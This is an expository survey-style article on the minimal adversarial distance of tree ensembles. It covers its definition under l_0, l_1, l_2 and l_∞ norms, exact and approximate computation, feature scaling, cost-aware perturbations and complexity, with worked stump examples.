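# Minimal adversarial distance of tree ensembles: defining, computing and comparing the smallest label-changing perturbation

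## What the minimal adversarial distance of a tree ensemble is

The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes a classifier predict another label. Its symbol here is ε*, though many papers use r*. The distance measures robustness, because every input closer to the original than this distance gets the same label. The idea applies to any classifier and comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can fool learned models and how to prevent it. A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests, whose trees are trained independently, and gradient boosted decision trees (GBDT), in which each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it.

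### Trees, boxes and leaf tuples

A decision tree tests an input one feature at a time. Each internal node holds a feature and a threshold η. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the input goes to the left child if the feature's value is at most η and to the right child otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number.

If a tree first tests x1 ≤ 0.5 and then, on the left branch, x2 ≤ 0.2, an input reaches the right-hand leaf of the second test exactly when x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.2. The inputs that reach this leaf therefore form a box, with one interval for each feature and infinite ends wherever the path sets no limit. Chen and colleagues compute all the boxes of a tree by passing intervals down from the root, whose box is the whole input space. A test x_j ≤ η changes only the interval for feature j. The left child's upper end drops to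 η if it was higher, and the right child's lower end rises to η if it was lower. For a tree with n nodes and d features, this takes time proportional to nd. Every input ends in exactly one leaf, so the leaf boxes of a single tree fill the space without overlapping.

An ensemble sends the same input down each of its K trees and adds up the values of the K leaves it reaches. With two classes, the label is the sign of the sum. (A forest that averages probabilities fits this form if we subtract a half from every leaf value.) With more classes, each leaf holds a score for every class. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) write the total score of a class as a constant plus a weighted sum of the trees' scores for it, and the label is the class with the largest total. They distinguish hard voting, where each tree casts one vote for one class, from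 soft voting, where each tree gives every class a graded score. Boosted trees from the XGBoost library use soft voting, while random forests can use either.

The sum depends only on which leaves the input reaches, so computing it requires only a list of K leaves, one from each tree, called a leaf tuple. Some tuples are impossible. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires x1 to be above 0.5 in one tree and a leaf that requires x1 to be below 0.3 in another. A tuple is valid if the boxes of its leaves share a point. The region they share is also a box, because intersecting boxes means intersecting their intervals feature by feature.

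A tuple is valid if all K of its boxes overlap together, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is enough to check that every pair overlaps. This is because, on any single feature, the interval with the highest lower end overlaps the interval with the lowest upper end. The highest lower end therefore lies below the lowest upper end, and every value between them belongs to all K intervals. Not all shapes have this property. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs and still have no point in common.

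Inside the shared box of a valid tuple, every tree gives a fixed output, so the label is fixed too. K trees of N leaves each produce at most N^K such boxes, a number that is finite but can be extremely large. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, a 2026 study of models that predict a kind of ground movement, relies on the output being constant within each box to check whether a model obeys physical rules. The gradient methods that work on neural networks fail here because a tiny step almost never leaves the current box, so the output does not change.

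### The definition and the four norms

Let f(x) be the label that the ensemble gives to the input x, and let δ be a vector of changes to its features. The minimal adversarial distance in the norm l_p is

ε*_p(x) = inf { ‖δ‖_p : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

where inf, the infimum, is the greatest number that no label-changing perturbation goes below. If the ensemble gives every input the same label, no such perturbation exists and the distance is infinite. With more than two classes any other label counts, so ε* is the smallest of the distances to the individual other classes. Papers usually start from correctly classified inputs, for which "another label" and "a wrong label" mean the same thing.

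The norm decides what "small" means. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, work with four:

- l_0 counts the features that change and ignores by how much. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.) Its minimisers touch few features and may move them a long way.
- l_1 adds up the absolute changes. It also favours changes to few features, but it charges for their size.
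- l_2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It favours small changes spread over more features.
- l_∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Once one feature has moved by some amount, all the others may move as far for free.

The l_∞ norm of a perturbation is at most its l_2 norm, which is at most its l_1 norm, so an input's minimal distances follow the same order. The l_0 distance counts the changed features and is not part of this ordering.

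The boxes reduce this optimisation over infinitely many points to a choice among finitely many boxes. The nearest point to x in a box is reached by moving each feature just far enough to enter its interval, and leaving it unchanged if it is already inside. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that this gives the shortest distance in all the norms above, in time proportional to the number of features. Then ε* is the smallest of these distances over all valid leaf tuples whose label differs from f(x). The number of boxes makes this minimum difficult to compute, and finding it exactly is NP-complete in general.

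The distance is an infimum rather than a minimum because the boxes are half-open. Under the rule "left if at most η", the right-hand side begins just above η. An input at 0 crosses a threshold of 0.3 with a change of 0.31 or 0.3001, but a change of exactly 0.3 leaves it on the left. The distance is therefore 0.3, even though no perturbation of that size changes the label. In the other direction, an input at 0.6 reaches the left side by landing exactly on 0.3, so a smallest perturbation does exist.

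Software packages differ on which end of each interval they include. Khouna and colleagues include the upper end for scikit-learn random forests and the lower end for XGBoost, so in XGBoost the climb has a smallest perturbation and the descent does not, the reverse of scikit-learn. Wang and colleagues use one rule for trees and the other for stumps (the one-split trees of the next example) in the same paper. Most authors write "min" and treat the boxes as closed. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001, about the size of their solver's numerical tolerance, so that the point it returns lies across the threshold.

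None of this changes the value of ε*, but it can change the number of inputs that withstand every change of size up to and including ε. An input with ε* equal to ε is counted if and only if no perturbation attains the infimum.

### Three stumps worked through

A stump is a tree with a single split. Suppose an ensemble has three stumps and takes inputs with two features, x1 and x2. The first stump outputs +1 if x1 is above 0.3, the second if x2 is above 0.3, and the third if x1 is above 0.5. Otherwise each outputs −1. The label is the sign of the sum of the three outputs. At the input (0, 0), all three stumps output −1, so the sum is −3 and the label is negative.

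Three stumps with two leaves each give eight leaf tuples. Two of them are invalid, because x1 cannot be above 0.5 for the third stump and at most 0.3 for the first. The thresholds tell the same story: they cut x1 into three intervals and x2 into two, which makes six boxes. The label becomes positive once at least two stumps output +1. If only x1 moves, and ends between 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is −1. If only x2 moves, the sum is also −1, however far it goes. Together with the box around the input itself, that leaves three boxes with a positive label:

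| Box with a positive label | Nearest corner or edge point | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 above 0.5, x2 at most 0.3 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 above 0.3 and at most 0.5, x2 above 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
| x1 above 0.5, x2 above 0.3 | (0.5, 0.3) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| **ε\* (smallest in the column)** | | **1** | **0.5** | **0.424** | **0.3** |

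The label flips if x1 passes 0.5, or if x1 and x2 both pass 0.3. The first change is smaller under l_0 and l_1. The second is smaller under l_2, where its size is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.424, and under l_∞, where its size is 0.3. For general p, the second change has size 0.3 · 2^(1/p), which equals 0.5 when p is about 1.36. The nearest positive box therefore lies to the side of the input for smaller p and diagonally from it for larger p.

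The last three entries of the bottom row are infima that no perturbation attains, because all three stumps require values strictly above their thresholds. The l_0 distance of 1 is attained, because changing only x1, to 0.6, flips the label.

### From a distance to a yes/no question and back

Much of the literature determines only whether any label change exists within a given radius ε, without computing ε*. Chen and colleagues call this the decision problem of robustness verification. The answer is no for every radius below ε* and yes for every radius above it.

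That makes binary search possible. The search starts with a lower bound at which the answer is no (0 always works) and an upper bound equal to the size of a known label-changing perturbation. Each step tests the midpoint, which becomes the new upper bound if the answer is yes and the new lower bound if it is no, so the gap halves. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives the number of steps as log2(G/t), rounded up, where G is the initial gap and t is the tolerance.

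In the three-stump example under the l_2 norm, the search starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.5, the distance needed to change the label by moving x1 alone. Each step checks whether the label can change within the midpoint of the current bounds. It cannot change within 0.25 or 0.375, can within 0.4375, and cannot within 0.40625. After these four checks, ε* lies between 0.40625 and 0.4375, and nine checks in total would locate it to within 0.001. If relative accuracy matters more, Nelson and colleagues check the geometric mean of the two bounds instead of the midpoint, which requires a lower bound above zero. Starting from 0.01 and 1, nine checks bring the bounds within 1% of each other.

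For tree ensembles in l_∞, the search can find ε* exactly. The l_∞ distance to a box is the largest move any one feature must make, and each move ends at a threshold, so ε* must equal the gap between some feature's value and one of that feature's thresholds. In the example, the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.5, so checking one radius between them determines which is ε*.

The other direction is easier still, because knowing ε* gives the answer for every radius except possibly ε* itself. The two problems are therefore about equally hard in the worst case, as Chen and colleagues note. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) adds that answering the question for a single fixed ε may be much easier in practice. One reason is that a fixed radius lets the solver discard every leaf whose box is out of reach before it starts.

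Both forms are in current use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method that encodes the model and the distance as logical formulas and runs a solver repeatedly under binary search. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, uses only the yes/no form. Its exact test is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A network connection counts as certified if the program has no solution, meaning that no permitted change takes the detector's score below the alarm threshold. The study uses an exact test because a search that moves one coordinate at a time might miss evasions that require several features to move together. In the three-stump example, changing each feature separately from (0,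 0) finds a label change at l_∞ distance 0.5 but misses the one at 0.3.

### Why attacks bound the distance from above and verifiers from below

An attack is an algorithm that looks for a label-changing perturbation. If it finds one, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on ε*, because ε* is the infimum of the sizes of all such perturbations. If it finds none, that proves nothing about ε*. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the upper bound for attacks on neural networks in all four norms, but the argument holds for any model. They also run many attacks on each input and keep the smallest result. This tightens the upper bound, but without further information, the gap between it and ε* is unknown.

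A verifier works from the other side. It tries to prove that no label change exists within some radius, and each radius for which it succeeds is a lower bound on ε*. Wang and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not, and complete if it also recognises every input that is robust. A complete verifier combined with binary search gives ε* itself. A sound but incomplete one sometimes has to answer "unknown", and its largest proved radius may fall short of ε*. (Readers who move between papers should watch the wording. Chen and colleagues ask whether a label change exists, Wang and colleagues whether the label holds, so a "yes" in one paper is a "no" in the other.)

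The three stumps illustrate both errors. In l_2, an attack that moves only x1 finds a perturbation of size 0.5. A crude verifier considers each stump separately and adds up the worst outputs. Up to a radius of 0.3, no stump can change its output, so the label is safe. Just beyond 0.3, the first and second stumps could each output +1, so the verifier can no longer rule out a positive sum. However, a perturbation of l_2 size 0.35 can push either feature past 0.3 but not both. The attack and the verifier therefore bracket the true value of 0.424 between 0.3 and 0.5. In l_∞, every feature can move by the full radius at the same time, so the verifier's bound of 0.3 is exact on this example.

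### Where the measure comes from

Lowd and Meek (2005) defined this quantity in *Adversarial Learning* under an earlier name, the minimal adversarial cost. They imagined a spammer who can query a filter and wants to get a message through that is as close as possible to the one the spammer would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest weighted l_1 distance from that ideal message to any input the classifier lets pass. Nelson and colleagues restated it as an infimum and allowed weighted l_p costs.

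Kantchelian and colleagues credit their definition of the "optimal evasion problem" to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), which first appeared in 2013. The two formulations are close, but Kantchelian and colleagues minimise the distance, while Biggio and colleagues fix a maximum distance and look within it for the input that the classifier rates as least malicious. They chose this because an input that only just crosses the boundary is a weak attack, which the defender can stop by shifting the decision threshold a little. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the minimum-distance version to Szegedy and colleagues, who were looking for the smallest changes to an image that would mislead a deep network. Biggio and Roli consider that version better suited to studying a model's sensitivity than to fully assessing its security.

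Both versions of the problem can answer whether any input within a given distance changes the label. If the least malicious input within that distance is still on the malicious side, then none does. Solving the fixed-distance problem for different maximum distances therefore recovers ε*, provided each solution is exact. The 2013 paper's gradient descent could not do this for trees, which have no useful gradient.

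Kantchelian and colleagues supplied the missing exact method in 2016. They knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to disguise malicious PDF files and did not guarantee that its changes were minimal. Their method encodes the trees, the label change and the distance in a MILP and covers all four norms.

Research on counterfactual explanations has since arrived at the same minimisation problem. A counterfactual explanation tells a person, such as a rejected loan applicant, the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Khouna and colleagues compute such explanations for tree ensembles by minimising the distance to an input with the desired label. They can add conditions to keep the suggested change plausible and within the person's power. With two classes and no extra conditions, the minimum distance is ε*.

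## Choosing the norm, the feature scale and the permitted changes

A model and an input do not have a single ε*. The number depends on the norm, on the units of the features and on which changed inputs count as possible. A more general definition leaves room for all of these:

ε*(x) = inf { c(x, x′) : x′ ∈ F(x), f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

Here F(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker could turn x into, and c(x, x′) is the cost of that change. In the previous section, F(x) was the whole input space and c was the l_p norm of x′ − x.

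Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that plain l_p norms are a poor fit for tabular data, whose columns mix amounts, counts and categories. These norms became popular in research on images, where a small distance roughly means a change that people cannot see. Their counterexample is a fraud detector with two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is "imperceptible", and this does not matter to a fraudster who gets a $2,000 transaction past the detector. Most papers on tree ensembles still report l_p distances.

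### The attacker behind each norm

The l_0 distance suits an attacker who can change only a few features but can set those to any value. If some features are harder to change than others, the method of Kantchelian and colleagues can give each feature a weight and minimise the total weight of the changed features. The unweighted l_0 distance is always a whole number, so if changing one feature flips the label of almost every input in two models, nearly all the distances are 1 and the models can't be distinguished.

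The l_1 distance suits an attacker who pays for each unit of change and whose total cost is the sum of those payments, such as someone buying likes and retweets for a fake account. Real budgets that behave like l_2 are harder to find, because each further step along a feature adds more to the squared distance than the last. Kantchelian and colleagues remark that earlier work on evasion mostly used l_2 without discussing the choice.

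The l_∞ norm is a reasonable model of measurement error, where each reading may be slightly off. It is an odd model of an attacker with limited money, because it adds no cost for changing more features. It is popular for trees partly because it makes verification simpler. Each split tests one feature, and under l_∞ the allowed change to one feature does not depend on the changes to the others.

If all features are binary, the l_0, l_1 and l_2 norms rank changes identically, because flipping k features has size k in the first two and √k in the third. Any such change has an l_∞ size of 1, so the l_∞ distance is 1 for every input whose label can change. These results hold only if the solver restricts the features to 0 and 1. Trees usually split binary features at 0.5, so a solver that allows any real number moves features just past 0.5 and returns an impossible input, with half the true l_1,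 l_2 and l_∞ distances.

When a dataset mixes binary features with numerical features that lie between 0 and 1, no binary feature can flip at an l_∞ radius below 1, so a test at a radius of 0.1 or 0.3 examines only the numerical features. At radius 1, every feature can take any value.

### How the feature scale changes ε*

Rescaling a feature does not change a tree ensemble's predictions if the thresholds on that feature are rescaled too. Tree learning depends mostly on the order of the values, so people often train on raw units, but ε* is then a distance in those units.

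The three stumps of the previous section can be compared with a second model that has a single stump, which outputs +1 if x2 is above 0.45 and −1 otherwise. Both models give the input (0, 0) a negative label. Halving the unit of x1 doubles its values and moves its thresholds from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 1.0, but both models still give every input the same label.

| ε* at (0, 0) | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
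|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stump, either scale | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Three stumps, original scale | 1 | 0.5 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
| Three stumps, x1 doubled | 1 | 0.9 | 0.671 | 0.6 |

In l_2 and l_∞, the single stump is more robust than the three stumps on the original scale and less robust on the new one. In l_1, the three stumps are more robust on both scales, but their smallest label-changing perturbation changes. On the original scale, it moves x1 alone. After the doubling, it moves both features and has length 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, since moving x1 alone now has length 1.0.

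Multiplying a feature by some factor has the same effect on an l_p distance (for p above 0) as weighting changes in that feature by the same factor. Leaving features in their raw units therefore applies weights that nobody chose. With income in dollars and age in years, an l_1 distance treats a change of one dollar as equal to a change of one year.

The usual way to put features on a common scale is to normalise each one to [0, 1] by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. The range depends only on the two most extreme values, so a single outlier can change it greatly. If transactions run from $0 to $1,000, a change of $100 has size 0.1, but adding one transaction of $10,000 reduces that size to 0.01. Standardisation divides by the standard deviation instead, so it measures changes in standard deviations. A single outlier still affects this scale, but usually less.

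A log scale makes equal ratios equally far apart, so $200 is as far from $2,000 as $2,000 is from $20,000. This often suits amounts and counts that span several orders of magnitude, though zeros need separate treatment. Kireev and colleagues allow costs of the form K·|ψ(x) − ψ(x′)|, where K is a constant and ψ is an invertible function such as the logarithm. An increasing ψ maps each threshold η to ψ(η) and boxes to boxes, so the methods for computing ε* still apply. All models in a comparison need the same scale, with the same minimum, range or standard deviation.

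Even after normalisation, distances on different datasets are hard to compare. Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different group from Hongge Chen's in the previous section, measured the average l_∞ distance of ordinarily trained GBDT models on four datasets in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. It was 0.219 on breast-cancer, which has ten features, 0.061 on images of the digits 2 and 6, 0.034 on the genetic dataset cod-rna and 0.027 on ijcnn1, which records the state of a physical system over time. The first model is not eight times as safe as the last in practice, because a change of a tenth of the range can be huge for one quantity and trivial for another. A training radius that suits one dataset can also make a model much less accurate on another. When the same group trained random forests on cod-rna with an existing robust training method, the best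 validation accuracy was 79.5% at a radius of 0.2 and 91% at 0.03.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that researchers have picked a radius for each dataset arbitrarily, and proposes to pick it by its effect:

η(ε) = 1 − (adversarial accuracy at ε) / (ordinary accuracy)

The method trains an ordinary random forest as a reference model and searches for the ε at which η is about 10%, so the radii for two datasets at least harm the reference model to a similar degree. This choice is more systematic but still a convention, and the radii depend on the reference model. Deeper forests tended to give smaller radii on the larger or more complex datasets.

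### Comparing radii across norms

A model that withstands one kind of change can fail against another. Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 stumps that an earlier method had trained to withstand l_∞ perturbations. The training radius was 0.3 for both datasets, breast-cancer and images of the digits 1 and 5. They report the verified error, the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or the verifier cannot prove robust. Their verifier is complete for stumps under l_0 perturbations, so the l_0 errors are exact.

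| Perturbations allowed | Breast-cancer | MNIST 1 vs. 5 |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 size up to 0.3 | 10.94% | 3.30% |
| One feature, by any amount | 95.62% | 4.50% |

The l_1 radius in the first row is inferred, because Wang and colleagues list only the l_∞ training radius next to these results. The evidence for it comes from the other four datasets, where the same errors appear again in a second experiment whose l_1 radius equals the training radius.

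The jump from 10.94% to 95.62% reflects the size of the change as well as the norm. The l_1 test allows a total movement of 0.3, while the l_0 test lets one feature cross its whole range, a movement of up to 1 if the features lie in [0, 1]. At an l_1 radius of 1.0, the verified error of the l_∞-trained stumps on breast-cancer is 99.27%. This is consistent with the l_0 result, because any change to a single feature within [0, 1] has an l_1 size of at most 1.

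The 10.94% is also not fully independent of the l_∞ error at 0.3, which has the same value. Every perturbation of l_1 size 0.3 has an l_∞ size of at most 0.3, so a model that withstands all l_∞ perturbations up to that size also withstands the l_1 perturbations. For a more demanding comparison, Wang and colleagues choose radii such that neither set of perturbations contains the other, for example 0.3 in l_∞ and 1.0 in l_1.

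They do not test why changing one feature does so much less harm on the digits. A likely reason is that breast-cancer has only ten features for 20 stumps, so several stumps can share a feature, and changing it flips them together, whereas the digit images have 784 pixels. On average, an attacker could change 3.33 pixels in a digit image without changing the label, compared with 0.04 features on breast-cancer. Robustness can also fail to carry over in the other direction, as it did for the boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened against l_0 changes.

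### Which changes are possible

Many of the inputs near x make no sense as data. A count cannot be negative, a person's age does not fall, and an account cannot have half a follower. Removing such inputs from F(x) can only raise ε* or leave it as it was. The three stumps at (0, 0), back on their original scale, show how much it can matter:

| Permitted changes | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
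| Any | 1 | 0.5 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
| x1 cannot exceed 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
| x2 cannot change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole numbers only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 can only decrease | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

A lower bound proved without restrictions on how the input may change remains valid when restrictions are added, though it may be needlessly low. An attack gives an upper bound under those restrictions only if the input it found satisfies them.

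Some tools perturb the input first and repair it afterwards. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool whose constrained attacks round perturbed numbers to integers where necessary. In the example, an attack might find (0.31, 0.31), which rounds back to (0, 0), and the label change disappears. A solver that searches only whole numbers finds (1, 0). Anyone who repairs inputs afterwards therefore has to check the label again and may still miss the nearest valid change.

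One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. Switching from one category to another changes two columns, so the change has size 2 in l_0 and l_1, √2 in l_2 and 1 in l_∞. Kireev and colleagues halve the l_1 distance so that a switch counts once, then multiply it by the cost of the cheapest possible switch.

Silva and colleagues treat a one-hot encoded input as invalid unless every column is 0 or 1 and exactly one category per feature is active. Without such a rule, a solver can turn on a second category and leave the first one on, which gives the perturbation an l_1 size of 1 instead of 2, or 0.5 if the solver raises the second column only to the split threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues exclude these inputs by adding one linear constraint per group of columns, which requires exactly one column in the group to be active.

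The alternative is to number the categories, as *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* does. If four card types become 0, 1, 2 and 3, a switch from the first to the last is three times as large as a switch from the first to the second, only because of the numbering. The paper acknowledges this distortion.

Khouna and colleagues build all these restrictions into an exact search. They fix immutable features at their original values, which also covers attackers who control only some features, and they can restrict other features to moving in one direction. They can also require the result to look like ordinary data, as judged by an isolation forest, an outlier detector that measures how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest. Without that requirement, the share of nearest label-changing inputs that looked plausible ranged from 18% on a wheat seed dataset to 96% on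 a census dataset. On some datasets, the unrestricted ε* therefore mostly measures the distance to inputs that look anomalous.

AURORA gives distant examples less weight. Its distance is the number of changed one-hot columns plus a scaled Euclidean distance over the numerical features. Examples within a threshold distance get full weight, and those at twice the threshold get a tenth of that. The threshold is the sum of 2 for each categorical feature and the absolute median of each numerical feature. The absolute median is a questionable measure of plausible change, because adding a constant to every value of a feature changes its median but none of the distances.

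### Costs in place of a norm

Feature weights are the simplest way to describe an attacker's effort. Khouna and colleagues multiply the change in each feature by its own coefficient and add up the results. Chen and colleagues, in their work on security classifiers, go further and let the cost depend on the direction of the change. Their attacker minimises

Σ_j ( w_j⁺ · increase in feature j + w_j⁻ · decrease in feature j )

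where an infinite weight rules out a move. This is still a sum over features, so the exact MILP method can minimise it.

Their case study is a detector of spam links on Twitter with 25 features, each scaled to [0, 1]. They rate the cost of increasing and decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. For example, spammers can easily tweet less, but tweeting much more makes an account conspicuous, so it has medium cost. The ratings determine how far each feature may move during training. For one model, M1, the limits were 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0 for the four levels. The corresponding attack weights are inversely proportional to these limits: 1, 2, 4 and infinity.

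The table compares M1 with C1, a model trained with an ordinary l_∞ radius of 0.03. Each entry is the average minimal cost of changing the label, so higher is better within a row.

| Measure | Weights (negligible, low, medium, high) | C1 | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | **0.046** | 0.032 |
| l_2 | none | **0.036** | 0.027 |
| Cost 1 | 1, 2, 4, ∞ | 0.080 | **0.099** |
| Cost 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | **0.070** | 0.051 |
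| Cost 3 | 1, 1, 2, ∞ | **0.062** | 0.058 |
| Cost 4 | 1, 2, 2, ∞ | 0.054 | **0.056** |

M1 is clearly more robust than the other model under the costs it was trained for, slightly more robust under one other set, and less robust under the rest. Replacing the norm with a cost therefore settles which model is more robust only if the weights are right. M1 is also more accurate, at 98.24% against 96.59%. A third model, trained with an l_∞ radius of 0.1, is more robust than both on all six measures, but its accuracy is only 91.89%. The case for cost-aware training therefore rests on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

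Chen and colleagues base their weights on expert judgement of relative effort. Kireev and colleagues prefer to state costs in money where they can, and they point out that a defender does not need exact figures. If no estimate exceeds the attacker's actual cost, the computed ε* cannot exceed the true minimum cost, so it does not overstate robustness.

Measuring cost in money also lets us compare it with the attack's reward. Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by at least some margin, so the budget varies from input to input. If evading the detector costs at least $50, a fraudster would lose money by disguising a $20 transaction but could profit from disguising one worth $2,000.

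## Models whose exact distance is cheap to compute

Finding ε* is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, and most researchers expect none exists. Much of the difficulty comes from conflicts between trees, where a change that moves the input into a useful leaf of one tree may keep it out of a useful leaf of another. A single tree has no such conflicts. In an ensemble of stumps, they arise only between stumps that test the same feature, and some training methods prevent conflicts between deeper trees.

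### A single tree

For a single tree, ε* is the distance to the nearest leaf with another label. Passing intervals down from the root gives the leaf boxes, as before. A test x_j ≤ η turns the interval (l_j, r_j] into (l_j, min(r_j, η)] for the left child and (max(l_j, η), r_j] for the right child.

The distance from an input x to a box depends on how far each feature lies outside its interval. This gap is

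- δ_j = l_j − x_j if x_j ≤ l_j
- δ_j = 0 if l_j < x_j ≤ r_j
- δ_j = x_j − r_j if x_j > r_j

The l_p distance to the box is (Σ_j δ_j^p)^(1/p) for finite positive p, and the largest δ_j for l_∞. For l_0 it is the number of features outside their intervals. (A feature that sits exactly on l_j has a gap of 0 but still has to move, so l_0 counts it.)

Computing d gaps for every leaf of a tree with n nodes takes O(nd) time, meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to nd. In their paper on robustness verification, Chen and colleagues reduce this to O(n) for l_∞ by computing the distances on the way down the tree. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, do the same for the other norms. A step from a node to its child narrows one interval, so only one gap changes, from δ_j to δ′_j. The running distance Δ then becomes

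- max(Δ, δ′_j) for l_∞
- (Δ^p − δ_j^p + δ′_j^p)^(1/p) for finite positive p
- Δ + 1 for l_0 if the feature has just fallen outside its interval, and Δ otherwise

The program stores a single box, narrowing it as it moves down the tree and restoring it as it moves back up. The work per node is small and doesn't depend on the number of features.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, gives a small example tree. It first tests x1 ≤ 10. If yes, it tests x2 ≤ 5, which leads to leaves with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. If no, it tests x2 ≤ 8, which leads to leaves with scores of 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose a score above 0.5 means a positive label. The input (9.1, 0.1) reaches the leaf with score 0.2, so its label is negative.

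| Leaf score | Label | Gap in x1 | Gap in x2 | l_1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | positive | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | negative | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | positive | 0.9 | 7.9 | 8.8 |

The l_1 distance ε* is 4.9. The leaf at distance 0.9 is closer, but reaching it does not change the label.

### Stump ensembles in l_∞ and l_0

Each stump tests one feature, so we can group the stumps by feature and write their sum as

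F(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_d(x_d)

Each g_j is a step function that can change value only at the thresholds on feature j. Its value at x_j is the sum of the right-hand outputs of the stumps whose thresholds lie below x_j and the left-hand outputs of the other stumps on that feature. In the three-stump example, the first and third stumps both test x1, so g_1 is −2 up to 0.3, 0 between 0.3 and 0.5, and +2 above 0.5. The second stump tests x2, so g_2 is −1 up to 0.3 and +1 above it.

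Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use this structure to solve the l_∞ case exactly. Let y be the original label, +1 or −1. The attacker wants to make y·F as small as possible, and

min over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ) = Σ_j min over |δ_j| ≤ ε of y·g_j(x_j + δ_j)

The two sides are equal because an l_∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so the d-dimensional problem splits into d one-dimensional problems. A feature with T_j stumps has at most T_j + 1 constant pieces, and the algorithm checks every piece that a perturbation of size up to ε can reach. If the total stays above zero, no such perturbation changes the label. With T stumps in all, the check takes O(T log T) time, most of it for sorting thresholds.

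Andriushchenko and Hein also obtain provably minimal adversarial examples this way. A binary search over the T gaps between feature values and thresholds can find ε*, taking about ten checks for 1,000 stumps.

The l_0 case is even simpler. A changed feature can take any value, so Wang and colleagues compute how far each feature alone can move the ensemble's score toward the other label, then sort the features from largest effect to smallest. The l_0 distance is the number of features that must be changed, in that order, to flip the label. Once the thresholds are sorted, this takes O(T + d log d) time.

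At (0, 0), the sum of the three stumps is −3. The table shows how much each feature can raise it.

| | Moves up to 0.3 | Moves just beyond 0.3 | Moves of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest increase from x1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Largest increase from x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest sum if both move | −3 | +1 | +3 |

For l_∞, the label flips just beyond 0.3, so ε* is 0.3. For l_0, the procedure changes x1 first because this can raise the sum by 4. That brings the sum to +1 and flips the label with one changed feature, so ε* is 1. The l_0 procedure would give the wrong answer for l_2, because it would move x1 past 0.5, although moving both features past 0.3 is a smaller change.

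### Why finite p is hard for stumps

For finite positive p, a perturbation of size at most ε satisfies Σ_j |δ_j|^p ≤ ε^p, so moving one feature leaves less room to move the others. In the l_2 version of the example, moving either feature by 0.3 raises the sum by 2 and adds 0.09 to the squared distance. Moving x1 by 0.5 raises the sum by 4 and adds 0.25. An increase of 4 is enough to flip the label, and the smallest perturbation that achieves it moves both features by 0.3. Its squared distance is 0.18, so ε* = √0.18 ≈ 0.424.

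This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks whether some of a set of items can fit in a bag of capacity C and together be worth at least D. Wang and colleagues prove that the stump problem is NP-complete by turning any knapsack problem into a stump ensemble, with one stump and one feature for each item:

| Knapsack problem | Stump ensemble |
|---|---|
| Weight w_i of item i | Threshold i is w_i^(1/p) away from the input |
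| Value v_i of item i | Crossing threshold i lowers the sum by v_i |
| Capacity C | Perturbations of size up to C^(1/p) |
| Target value D | The sum starts at D |

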